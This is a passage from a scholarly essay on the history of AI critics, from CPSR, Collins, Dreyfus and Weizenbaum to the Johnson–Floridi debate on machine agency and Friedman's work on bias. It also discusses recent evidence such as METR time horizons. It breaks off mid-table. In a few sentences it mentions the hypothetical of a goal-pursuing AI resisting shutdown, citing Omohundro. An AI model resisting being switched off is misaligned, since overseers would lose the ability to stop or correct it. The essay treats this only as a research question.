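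Finn and DuPont think CPSR gradually adopted Silicon Valley's faith in technology and gave up its earlier aim of limiting what computers do. It did come to support encryption and other technical remedies for social problems, and its Washington office lobbied officials directly. But its members did not simply take on their donors' views. They publicly attacked a marketing database of American households built by Lotus, the company Kapor had founded. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which became a leading privacy group under CPSR's former Washington director, Marc Rotenberg.

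CPSR kept losing members until it dissolved in May 2013. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* announces the dissolution and the organisation's final award, to its first executive director, who had died in 2010. It also quotes from a passage in Wiener's 1960 article on automation where he tells scientists to keep asking whether their own work serves the ends they believe in.

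## Why did the critics doubt what AI could do, and how have those doubts held up?

CPSR's case against military AI depended on a doubt about what computers could do, and most of the other critics had such doubts too. People tend to lump them together as scepticism about AI, but a critic could hold any one of these without the others:

- A machine cannot acquire what people learn by living in a society. Collins believed this, and Dreyfus had argued something similar before him.
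- A machine will fail in conditions its designers did not foresee, as Suchman, Parnas and CPSR all warned.
- People exaggerate what machines can do because it brings them money or influence. Woolgar and Vaux both studied how AI's promoters talked.

The critics had different doubts about AI. Parnas, for example, had no theory of society, and Collins thought expert systems could be useful. Testing these doubts also requires different kinds of evidence. The motives of someone selling a program do not show whether it works, and a program that works in tests may still fail in a war.

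### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Collins's doubt is easiest to understand from a laser he studied early in his career. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells the story. Scientists who built the laser from circuit diagrams naturally put its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its way of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept one lead short, which turned out to be essential, but the scientists could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

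A knowledge engineer who interviewed those scientists would probably not have heard about the length of the lead. Collins therefore expected expert systems to help mainly experts, who could fill the gaps themselves, and he was largely right about these systems. Ennals noted in a review of *Artificial Experts* when it came out that this limitation would be awkward for companies selling them.

Dreyfus was less accurate about chess. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, says Dreyfus predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Grandmasters seemed to take in the whole board at once, while a computer had to search a tree of moves that soon grew too large. But computers became able to beat anyone by searching a few moves further and scoring the positions they reached. Collins says that Dreyfus "was not as wrong as it appears", because he helped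 to show that the machines did not play as people do. He may have helped to show this, but his prediction was about who would win, and it was wrong.

### BACON and the sociologists

In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued in *Social Studies of Science* that AI had already refuted the sociology of scientific knowledge. He was criticising the "strong programme", which looks for social causes of all scientific beliefs, including the true ones. He cited programs, written by the AI founder Herbert Simon and his colleagues, that had rediscovered famous scientific laws. A computer has no career, colleagues or political interests, so Slezak concluded that discovery does not depend on them.

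BACON was the best known of the programs. Alai (2004), in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, describes how the first version searched columns of numbers with a few simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. If a quantity had the same value in every row, BACON treated it as constant.

To find Kepler's third law, BACON started with the planets' distances from the sun (D) and the times they take to orbit it (P). The table shows the rules applied to three planets, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years.

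| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

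BACON found Boyle's law in a similar way from the pressure and volume of a gas. A later version received only the names of some wires and batteries and the currents they produced. It postulated a property of the wires, which physicists call conductance, to account for the differences in current.

Collins replied to Slezak in the same journal, and Simon added his own comments in 1991. Collins had reason to take the challenge seriously, because he thought that knowledge belongs to social groups and wrote in *Artificial Experts* that an intelligent machine "seems to contradict a basic premise" of his field. His theory suggests the answer that BACON never worked alone. People had chosen distance and time as the quantities that mattered, measured them, put them in columns and recognised the result as a law.

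Simon wanted to find a set of psychological processes sufficient to explain discovery. He acknowledged that the program BACON did not deal with where its data came from, as Downes (1990) notes in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*. To fill that gap, Simon helped write KEKADA, which simulated the experiments Hans Krebs used to work out how the body makes urea. Downes objects that KEKADA models one scientist, although Krebs's assistant did all the experiments for much of the time. But he adds that one could in principle simulate two scientists and how they worked together.

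STAHL, a program from the same group, gave the sociologists better evidence than BACON did. It worked out what substances consist of from descriptions of chemical reactions. Given the reactions as eighteenth-century phlogiston theorists described them, it inferred that charcoal contains phlogiston, which does not exist. Given descriptions that used oxygen instead, it produced the modern answers. STAHL followed the same rules both times, so the difference came from the people who had described the reactions.

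Slezak's refutation therefore failed, because the programs were not isolated from society in the way his argument required. Alai also reports the philosopher Donald Gillies's objection that Simon's programs had found no new law. This was a fair objection to those programs, but it gave no reason to think that no machine could do better.

Machines have since done much better, most clearly in mathematics. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

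Slezak's argument still fails despite these results, because the systems that produced them learned from an enormous amount of human writing and so are even less isolated from society than BACON was. Sociologists can still say that knowledge comes from communities, but they can no longer use that theory to predict that machines will not discover anything.

### What Collins says about language models

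Collins has changed his position. In 2024 he said that language models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did, because they can absorb a society's language by themselves. Collins and Thorne call the success of these models a triumph for the sociology of knowledge.

Collins's remaining objection is about where language models learn. A child first learns in a small group of people it can trust, who call the same thing by the same name every day. A language model starts with the internet, where every opinion is available and nobody has told it whom to believe. Developers correct it afterwards, which Collins compares to bringing up a child in reverse. He once claimed that there were things machines could never have. He now suggests that a machine would need something like a family upbringing to acquire a moral compass, and says this no longer seems beyond future technology.

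Scientists also learn from colleagues what not to read. When Collins asked physicists why they would ignore a professional-looking paper from the fringe of their field, they said they had never heard of the author or the journal and that the style was slightly off. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues asked several models to write up an imaginary detection of a black hole and a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun. Neutron stars can't exceed about two and a half times the sun's mass, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that the detector could not have picked up such a system.

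The same researchers uploaded ten fringe physics papers to a customised version of ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative. Physicists scored its answers between 0 and 2 out of 10, compared with 6 to 10 for the ordinary version. The experiment shows how easily somebody could build a misleading adviser, but it's weak evidence about the model's judgement because the model was following instructions. A better test would have supplied the papers without telling the model to trust them.

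Collins and Thorne's boldest claim, about original thought, is that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing down the answers. Their main example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two holding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds.

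In 2023 ChatGPT advised switching doors in the Monty Hall problem even when the doors were made of glass, so that the contestant could see the car. A later version of ChatGPT got this right, but Collins and Thorne think that people had probably discussed the glass doors online by then, or that developers had inserted the answer. So in April 2025 they tried a new version of the puzzle, set after the apocalypse, when a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Anyone who wants the goat should stick with the first box. All 20 models recommended switching, while the ten people whose answers they kept all considered that the survivor might prefer the goat.

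This striking result comes from a small comparison. Collins and Thorne collected 14 human answers and discarded four, two of them because they gave no explanation. The models' answers also fit a defensible reading of the question, since the aim of a "Monty Hall game" is normally to win the car.

Another of their tests counts against their explanation. Collins invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail that reveals where the car is. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The model may have extended what it had learned about glass doors to a different kind of clue, which would be a modest example of what they think models cannot do.

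Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it. They can therefore explain failure by saying that the models don't understand, and success by saying that the models have read the paper. A fairer test needs problems whose answers nobody has written down, such as unsolved problems in mathematics. Collins and Thorne wrote that language models were at PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought. AlphaEvolve's method counts against their claim about original thought, because nobody had written it down before.

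Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to what they call "hypernormal" science, where everyone agrees on the procedures and progress takes only time and resources. Collins might put mathematics there, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. But skilled people had worked on matrix multiplication for decades without finding AlphaEvolve's method, and calling a problem routine after a machine has made progress on it would make the theory impossible to refute. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that future developments could prove their arguments wrong, and that critics had declared most of AI's breakthroughs impossible before they happened.

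Since then, Collins, Thorne and colleagues (2026), in *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge*, have sorted the models' failures into 13 kinds. They criticize the models for a "response imperative", the tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis. They still consider the models useful, according to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026).

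The philosopher Céline Budding offers a different reply to Collins. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), she argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which is based on the structures inside a system that cause its behaviour. Collins could accept all this and still ask whether the model belongs to a community, because he defines tacit knowledge by community membership.

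### Tasks the designers did not foresee

Expert systems were brittle because they could do only what their rules covered. The designers of a language model do not foresee most of the tasks people give it, yet it often succeeds at them. Anyone who thought this brittleness was a permanent feature of AI was wrong.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured the change using a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon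 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

Succeeding half the time is good enough when a programmer can check the result and try again, but it would be useless for a missile-warning system. CPSR was worried about decisions that would have to be right on the first attempt. In the 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about five times shorter than those they completed half the time. Longer time horizons therefore do little to address the doubts of CPSR or Parnas, who were asking for a kind of reliability that METR does not measure.

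The tests also leave out much of what Collins cares about. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

Models do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

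Collins would explain this weakness by saying that researchers learn from one another what is worth testing. A more ordinary explanation is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. If training is the cause, models should improve as developers find better ways to score judgement, whereas if Collins is right, the weakness should last until machines can take part in expert groups. Telling the two explanations apart will take several rounds of such tests.

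Forecasting contests are a useful check, because nobody can look up the results in advance. In contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems at first, but the gap has since narrowed. A model can draw on past events and other people's opinions to make a forecast, but it has to judge which information to trust, and Collins thought that models were badly equipped for this.

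### Who gains from the claims?

It was sensible to distrust AI's promoters in the 1980s, as buyers of expert systems found out. Such distrust is still common. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that talk of existential risk mainly distracts people from surveillance and the power of a few companies, and that an investment bubble has inflated such talk. The paper is dated 30 November 2025, so a year of later evidence is now available.

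El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI, or any acceleration that might suggest it. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

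El Louadi's claim that there was no sign of acceleration therefore looked wrong within a year. His narrower claim, that no system improves itself without people, still stands, because METR measured how much AI speeds up a company that people run.

Two of his arguments were weak even in 2025. One relied on a graph of steady progress with no sudden bend. By his own account, he used a standard formula to calculate how much the models should have improved given the growth in computing power. He did not plot their actual results, so the line would have been smooth however the models had performed.

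He also argued that annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%. A model that goes from 88% to 91.6% gains only 3.6 points but eliminates 30% of its remaining mistakes.

El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. Those years are very weak evidence against Good's theory, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research. Even a firm believer in the theory would not have expected an explosion under those conditions.

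His complaints about concentrated power do not depend on any of this. Even METR's assessment gives a suspicious reader some support, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement about a company that controlled what METR could publish, although METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

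Suspicion is a good reason to ask for independent tests, but it cannot predict their results. Although it served people well in 1985, it would have misled them in 2025. Specialists with no wish to play down AI have also underestimated it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR revisits the forecasts for 2026 that she had made in January. Within weeks, those about software seemed to her much too conservative.

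### Why a doubt about ability became a reason to ignore goals

Someone who is sure that nobody will build a highly capable machine has no reason to study what goals it might have. Collins comes close to this position in his 2024 article, where he sets aside the danger of a singularity without asking what a superintelligent machine would do. He traces the fear to the idea that intelligence sits in the brain and that a bigger brain has more of it. He thinks instead that brains mostly draw knowledge from the groups around them, so he sees no reason to expect computers to reach superintelligence by designing cleverer computers.

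AI-risk writers mostly argued conditionally. Good asked what would follow if people built an ultraintelligent machine, and Omohundro asked what a system would do if it pursued an objective and could predict the effects of being switched off. A reader can accept either argument while doubting that such a machine will ever exist. To dismiss the subject, she would have to be almost certain that it won't. Most people insure their homes against fires they don't expect, and in the same way, even a 5% chance of such a machine in her lifetime would justify having some people work on the problem.

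Collins cannot supply that certainty. He defends saying that machines will "never" do something on the grounds that it challenges their builders to explain how they did it, and that everyone learns something when the critic turns out to be wrong. This is a reasonable way to criticise a technology, but it makes "never" a poor guide to which dangers people can safely ignore.

How many people should work on the problem, and how soon, depends on how likely the machine is, which the conditional argument does not establish. Critics were entitled to reject forecasts such as Vinge's. In 1985, when expert systems were the leading programs, a critic could reasonably spend most of her time on the use of computers in offices and missiles. Given the evidence from 2026, critics can no longer justify ignoring capable machines on those grounds. That evidence does not show that such machines will have dangerous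 goals, because a time horizon measures how long a task a model can finish, not whether the model would let someone stop it partway through.

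## Did the two sides ever argue with each other, and why so rarely?

The two sides did argue, but mostly about who is responsible when a computer makes a decision, and hardly ever about AI risk. Weizenbaum started the first of these arguments with his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he still thought people should not let it make certain decisions.

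### Weizenbaum's two objections

In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may get some right. He objects that they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He adds that we don't yet know how to make computers wise, so we should not yet give them tasks that demand wisdom.

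Building a wise computer would remove the objection about wisdom but not the other one, because Weizenbaum thought that a computer's experience of the world would always differ from a person's. He thought its intelligence would remain alien on some human matters, however powerful it became.

Weizenbaum drew on social critics such as Lewis Mumford and Hannah Arendt and on his own experience of programming. He came from Germany, and the way German academics had behaved under Hitler troubled him as he watched his colleagues at MIT.

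McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book and attributed its views to the "new left". *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) answered that people had once used the word "commie" for the same purpose. McCarthy had also taken Weizenbaum to mean that computers could not reason as powerfully as humans, so Weizenbaum quoted his own sentence saying that he could set no such limit.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum came closest to a real exchange over psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too. He thought many surgeons, after years of cutting and sewing, come to see everyone as an object, and he feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves that way. He ended by saying it was no wonder he and McCarthy "talk past one another".

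McCarthy was a founder of AI but not of machine ethics, which Moor helped to establish. Moor's proposal to test how well computers make decisions is a good answer to the objection about wisdom. It is a weaker answer to the objection about psychotherapy, because a trial that counted recoveries would not detect a change in how patients saw themselves. Moor shared some of Weizenbaum's concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he warned that people would erode human responsibility if they handed decisions to computers without establishing that the computers were competent.

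Weizenbaum's later quarrels were again with AI's promoters. In The New York Review of Books, he reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book about the Japanese Fifth Generation project and mocked the "foggy language" of computer enthusiasts. Their exchange of letters was more bitter, although Weizenbaum and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than two decades. Weizenbaum wrote that Feigenbaum and McCorduck's letter so offended his sense of genuine discussion that he was embarrassed to answer it. McCarthy (1988) also responded to social scientists in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, which discussed a collection that examined AI through philosophy, history and other disciplines. So the founders of AI read some of their critics, but these arguments were mainly about AI's methods and promises, not about what goals a capable machine would have.

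### Who is to blame when the computer is wrong?

Weizenbaum also worried that a computer's decision would be hard to contest, since no human would be responsible for it any longer. Berry (2023) notes in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum foresaw this problem as early as 1972. Other people turned this worry into research.

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that designers were making this problem worse. They held that responsibility requires intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about something, and that computers lack it. For the second claim they relied on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. His answers look fluent, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle thought the same was true of computers.

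A program that talks to its user like a person can seem to be an agent standing between the user and the designer, and the user may blame it when something goes wrong. Friedman and Kahn therefore wanted designers to let people handle files and other objects directly, without a simulated helper. They preferred programs that only recommend a decision over programs that also carry it out. Like Suchman, they also recommended participatory design.

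Their advice is better supported than their argument about the Chinese room, because a hospital that chose to rely on a medical program could still be at fault even if the program understood everything it said.

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students to find out whether people hold computers responsible for errors. The students considered two imaginary errors. In one, a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, it rejected a qualified job applicant. Of the students, 79% thought computers could make decisions and 45% thought they could have intentions. About a fifth consistently blamed the computer for the errors.

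The students' reasons make that last figure less striking. When they blamed the computer, they nearly always pointed to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, they usually said the people had been negligent or had otherwise fallen short of a reasonable standard. Blaming the computer may therefore have meant little more than calling it a cause. Friedman and Millett concluded that designers should make it clear that a human "who", not a computer "what", is responsible. But they did not report whether students who blamed the computer blamed people any less, which is the effect designers should worry about most.

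The radiation example was realistic. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and slow investigation of the first accidents. The engineers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any one person.

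### Floridi and Sanders against Johnson

Some philosophers thought that people should stop looking for a responsible human in every such case. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed to count some software as a moral agent, without claiming that it had a mind or free will. Whether something is an agent depends, in their view, on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At the chosen level, the thing must pass three tests:

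- It is interactive, so its state changes in response to a stimulus.
- It is autonomous, so its state can also change without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, so it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson later described a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns from each attempt which methods work best. Someone who watches only its traffic will see it respond to what it finds, act without prompting, and change its methods, so at that level it is an agent. Floridi and Sanders would then set a threshold, such as altering no computer without the owner's permission, and judge the program morally evil if any of its actions crossed it. But someone who reads the code will see a fixed rule for learning, and at that level the program may no longer count as adaptable.

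Floridi and Sanders distinguished accountability from responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry (2012) explains this with their comparison to dogs. People correct or punish a dog that wrecks a sofa without supposing that it is responsible in the way an adult is. Similarly, they can modify or delete a harmful program even if they cannot work out which human to blame.

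Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, denied that any computer could be a moral agent by itself. Her argument has two halves, which she runs together:

1. A moral agent's behaviour comes from its mental states, which must include an intention to act, and it affects someone who can be helped or harmed.
2. An intention to act comes from the agent's freedom.
3. A computer's internal states can cause it to help or harm people, but they are not mental states and include no intention that comes from freedom.
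4. Therefore a computer is not a moral agent.
5. However, designers deliberately make a computer respond to its inputs in certain ways, and users set it to work for purposes of their own.
6. Therefore a computer is a moral entity, unlike a stone, and forms part of what its designers and users do.

To explain the second premise, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John shoots her, but Jack does not. John formed an intention and Jack did not, and Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

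The third premise is the weakest. Some programs do not behave deterministically, and a defender of machine agency might call that a kind of freedom. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether it resembles human freedom in the way that matters. If she is right, there is reason to doubt that computers could be moral agents, but her conclusion that they never can be does not follow.

The second half of Johnson's argument does not depend on a theory of freedom. A landmine may kill a child years after a battle. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, and none of them was near when it exploded, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it reacted to a footstep. Johnson says the same of the program that plants worms. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but that only means they took a risk.

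Johnson can accept the same facts about that program as Floridi and Sanders. Floridi and Sanders do not think it has free will, and Johnson does not deny that it acts without supervision and learns. They disagree about the effects of calling it an agent. Floridi and Sanders hoped that people would stop assigning responsibility "at any cost", which would also free the development of artificial agents from a limiting view. Johnson feared that people would come to think technology develops by itself and so give up trying to influence it.

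Johnson has the better argument about responsibility. Somebody has to delete the worm, compensate the owners of the computers and decide whether to allow such programs at all, and calling the program accountable does not settle who should do these things. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) used the method of levels to argue against its inventors, by looking at a program as its designer sees it. They concluded that the designer would keep strong moral responsibility even for a program that could rewrite all its own rules.

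The agent description is more useful for anyone trying to stop the program. A network manager who knows what the program looks for and how it learns might be able to predict which computer it will attack next, which the designer's intentions would not reveal. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers offered a compromise in which computers act on somebody's behalf, much as a lawyer acts for a client.

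Johnson's article is the clearest case of someone using STS to argue with machine ethics. She worked in a department of science, technology and society (STS) at the University of Virginia, and she cited STS scholars to support her claim that an artifact makes sense only as part of a sociotechnical system. She also cited Allen, Varner and Zinser.

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, called Floridi and Sanders's article seminal but objected to descriptions that separate computers from the people who make and use them. They also treated the dispute as a struggle over what such machines should mean to people, much as Woolgar had treated arguments about intelligence.

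Floridi and Sanders had not shown the same interest in STS, and they cited none of the nine critics. Other writers did bring the two literatures together. Miller and Larson's *Angels and artifacts* (2005) discussed both Latour's work on speed bumps and the work of Allen, Varner and Zinser. Adam, one of the nine, went further in "Ethics for Things" (2008), where she used Callon and Latour's approach to defend Floridi's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallach and Allen had acknowledged by 2012 that giving robots moral abilities while neglecting the sociotechnical systems around them could make responsibility more confusing.

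### Five explanations for the silence

Critics and machine ethicists argued several times before 2010, and sometimes learned from each other. None of these exchanges involved Yudkowsky, Omohundro or anyone else writing mainly about AI risk. The table lists what each of the usual explanations predicts.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Different objects of study | People argue only where their subjects overlap |
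| Disbelief in capability | Critics join in only if they expect capable machines |
| Separate institutions | People who argue share a field, a journal or a workplace |
| Opposed politics | People seldom argue across a political divide |
| Timing | Critics respond once there is something to respond to, if they still work on AI |

These people were exceptions, so their cases are better evidence of what made an argument possible than of why everyone else did not argue.

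The explanation that the two sides studied different things fits all of these exchanges. They concerned therapy programs, radiation machines and software on the internet, which either side could discuss without imagining a superintelligence. Nobody debated whether a capable machine would resist being switched off. But the explanation is not very informative, because people rarely argue about a subject they do not share. It also doesn't explain why so few critics became interested in the other side's subject.

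Disbelief in AI's capabilities explains the lack of argument less well. Weizenbaum expected very intelligent machines and joined the debate, as this explanation predicts. But Friedman and Kahn argued about machine agency while denying that computers had the capacity for it, and Johnson meant her conclusion to hold however independently future computers behaved. On the other side, Allen doubted in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that a singularity was coming and thought that machines able to follow moral principles were still a remote prospect, but he worked on machine ethics anyway. Disbelief better explains silence about AI risk than silence about machine ethics, because a philosopher can ask who is responsible for what even a fairly stupid program does.

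Separate institutions explain much better why the two sides so rarely argued, since those who did argue had a field or a journal in common. Weizenbaum and McCarthy belonged to the same field, and Weizenbaum wrote his book during a fellowship at Stanford, McCarthy's university. Johnson's article appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which had already published Floridi and Sanders. The 2008 articles by Johnson and Miller, by Grodzinsky and colleagues and by Adam all appeared in a single volume of the same journal. Keith Miller, a computer scientist, co-wrote three of the papers that engaged with the other side, so these exchanges depended on very few people. AI-risk writers worked on mailing lists and shared no comparable journal with the critics.

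McCarthy and Weizenbaum had the bitterest of these arguments even though their politics were opposed. They disagreed about the Defense Department as well as about computers, and McCarthy used Weizenbaum's supposed politics as a reason to distrust his book. This probably made the argument less productive, since each man spent much of his effort arguing about the other's motives. It may also have put off onlookers, but they left no record of it.

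Timing needs more care as an explanation, because it covers several kinds of silence. It fits machine ethics closely, since people there responded fairly quickly once there was a definite claim to dispute. Floridi and Sanders published in 2004, and Johnson, Miller and others had answered them within four years.

The critics had very little writing on AI risk to answer in the 1980s. Suchman could not have responded to Omohundro's argument in 1987, because he had not yet made it. But Wiener's warning about a machine's purpose had been in print since 1960, and Good's article since 1965. CPSR named an award after Wiener, but its members could admire him for what he wrote about scientists' responsibility without thinking much about goal-directed machines.

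By the time Yudkowsky published his plan in 2001, many of the critics were no longer working on AI. Forsythe had died, Agre was writing about networks and privacy, Suchman had spent years studying workplaces, and Edwards had turned to the history of climate science. To answer Yudkowsky, they would have had to return to AI to discuss a machine that nobody had built, proposed online by a writer with no university post. Timing only partly explains their silence, since they could still have read the plan, but there is no reason to suppose that most of them had heard of it.

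The writers on the other side had less excuse, but "ignored" suggests a decision, and an author who does not cite a book may never have come across it. The word is fairest where the older work dealt with the same question. Friedman and Kahn had published on whether computers can be responsible agents twelve years before Floridi and Sanders did, and Floridi and Sanders do not cite them. Yudkowsky had less reason to consult the critics in 2001, since a study of photocopiers did not address whether an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself.

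## How did the critiques become part of today's AI ethics?

AI ethics, the research community that studies fairness, accountability and harm in deployed AI, formed mainly in the 2010s. Some of its founders cited the older critics. Others, including Batya Friedman, reached similar ideas separately. Friedman and Kahn argued in 1992 that computers cannot be responsible for anything, and Friedman then studied how computer systems become unfair to people.

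### Bias as a design problem

In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three kinds of bias:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society, as when a designer builds in a prejudice that she may not know she has.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment. If a screen has room for only a few flights, the airlines at the top of the list will get most of the bookings.
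- Emergent bias appears when people use the system in conditions the designer did not expect. A machine with written instructions may suit office staff, but it will shut out people who cannot read if someone installs it in a public place.

Emergent bias resembles the trouble Suchman filmed people having with the photocopier, since both come from a mismatch between a design and its users. But nearly everyone struggled with the copier, while Friedman and Nissenbaum were interested in mismatches that hurt some groups more than others.

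This attention to design was still unusual. Brey (1998) observed that computer ethics tended to take the design of computers for granted and to ask only how people should use them or how governments should regulate their use. His examples included a collection that Nissenbaum had edited with Deborah Johnson.

Friedman and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design. Designers using this method list everyone a system will affect, including people who never touch it, such as patients whose records a hospital stores in it. They find out what these people care about, then check which technical features would help or hinder it. The method covers more people than the users whom participatory design brings into a project, but it gives designers more control over whose values count.

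### The New York institutes

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It reported that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Computer scientists were already working on mathematical definitions of fairness, and the report drew wide attention to the subject.

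Two research institutes in New York brought social scientists into the discussion. The technology scholar danah boyd founded Data & Society in 2014, and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in 2017. Suchman has advised AI Now. In *Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elish and boyd invited people who build machine-learning systems to think of their work as a kind of ethnography and to recognise that "all knowledge work is situated practice". That phrase sounds like Suchman, although feminist theorists of knowledge also used the word "situated".

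*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explicitly acknowledges its debt to Suchman, Collins, Agre and Forsythe, who it says had criticised an earlier wave of AI along similar lines. Its five authors included computer scientists, a legal scholar and Janet Vertesi, a sociologist of science and technology.

However, all four names appear in a single sentence, and the reference for Forsythe is to another scholar's introduction to her book. Selbst and colleagues relied mostly on other STS scholars for their analysis. One was Madeleine Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. AI ethics therefore drew more on the methods of STS than on the nine critics' arguments about AI.

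### Five traps and a bail hearing

Computer scientists use abstraction to make problems manageable. They describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. Selbst and colleagues argued that this goes wrong when the desired output is fairness, because courts and employers are fair or unfair, and a program is only one part of what they do. They described five traps:

- **Framing:** designers promise fairness but model only part of the system that has to be fair.
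- **Portability:** designers reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions do not hold.
- **Formalism:** designers treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness, although fairness also depends on procedure and context, and people dispute what it requires.
- **Ripple effect:** designers overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- **Solutionism:** designers do not consider that the best solution may involve no technology.

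A bail hearing, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, illustrates the framing trap. A risk tool estimates whether the defendant will fail to appear in court, and its developer may guarantee that its ratings treat racial groups equally. But the judge can ignore the rating. In the table's invented example, she releases all low-risk defendants but releases high-risk white defendants more often than high-risk Black ones.

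| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 100 | 100 |
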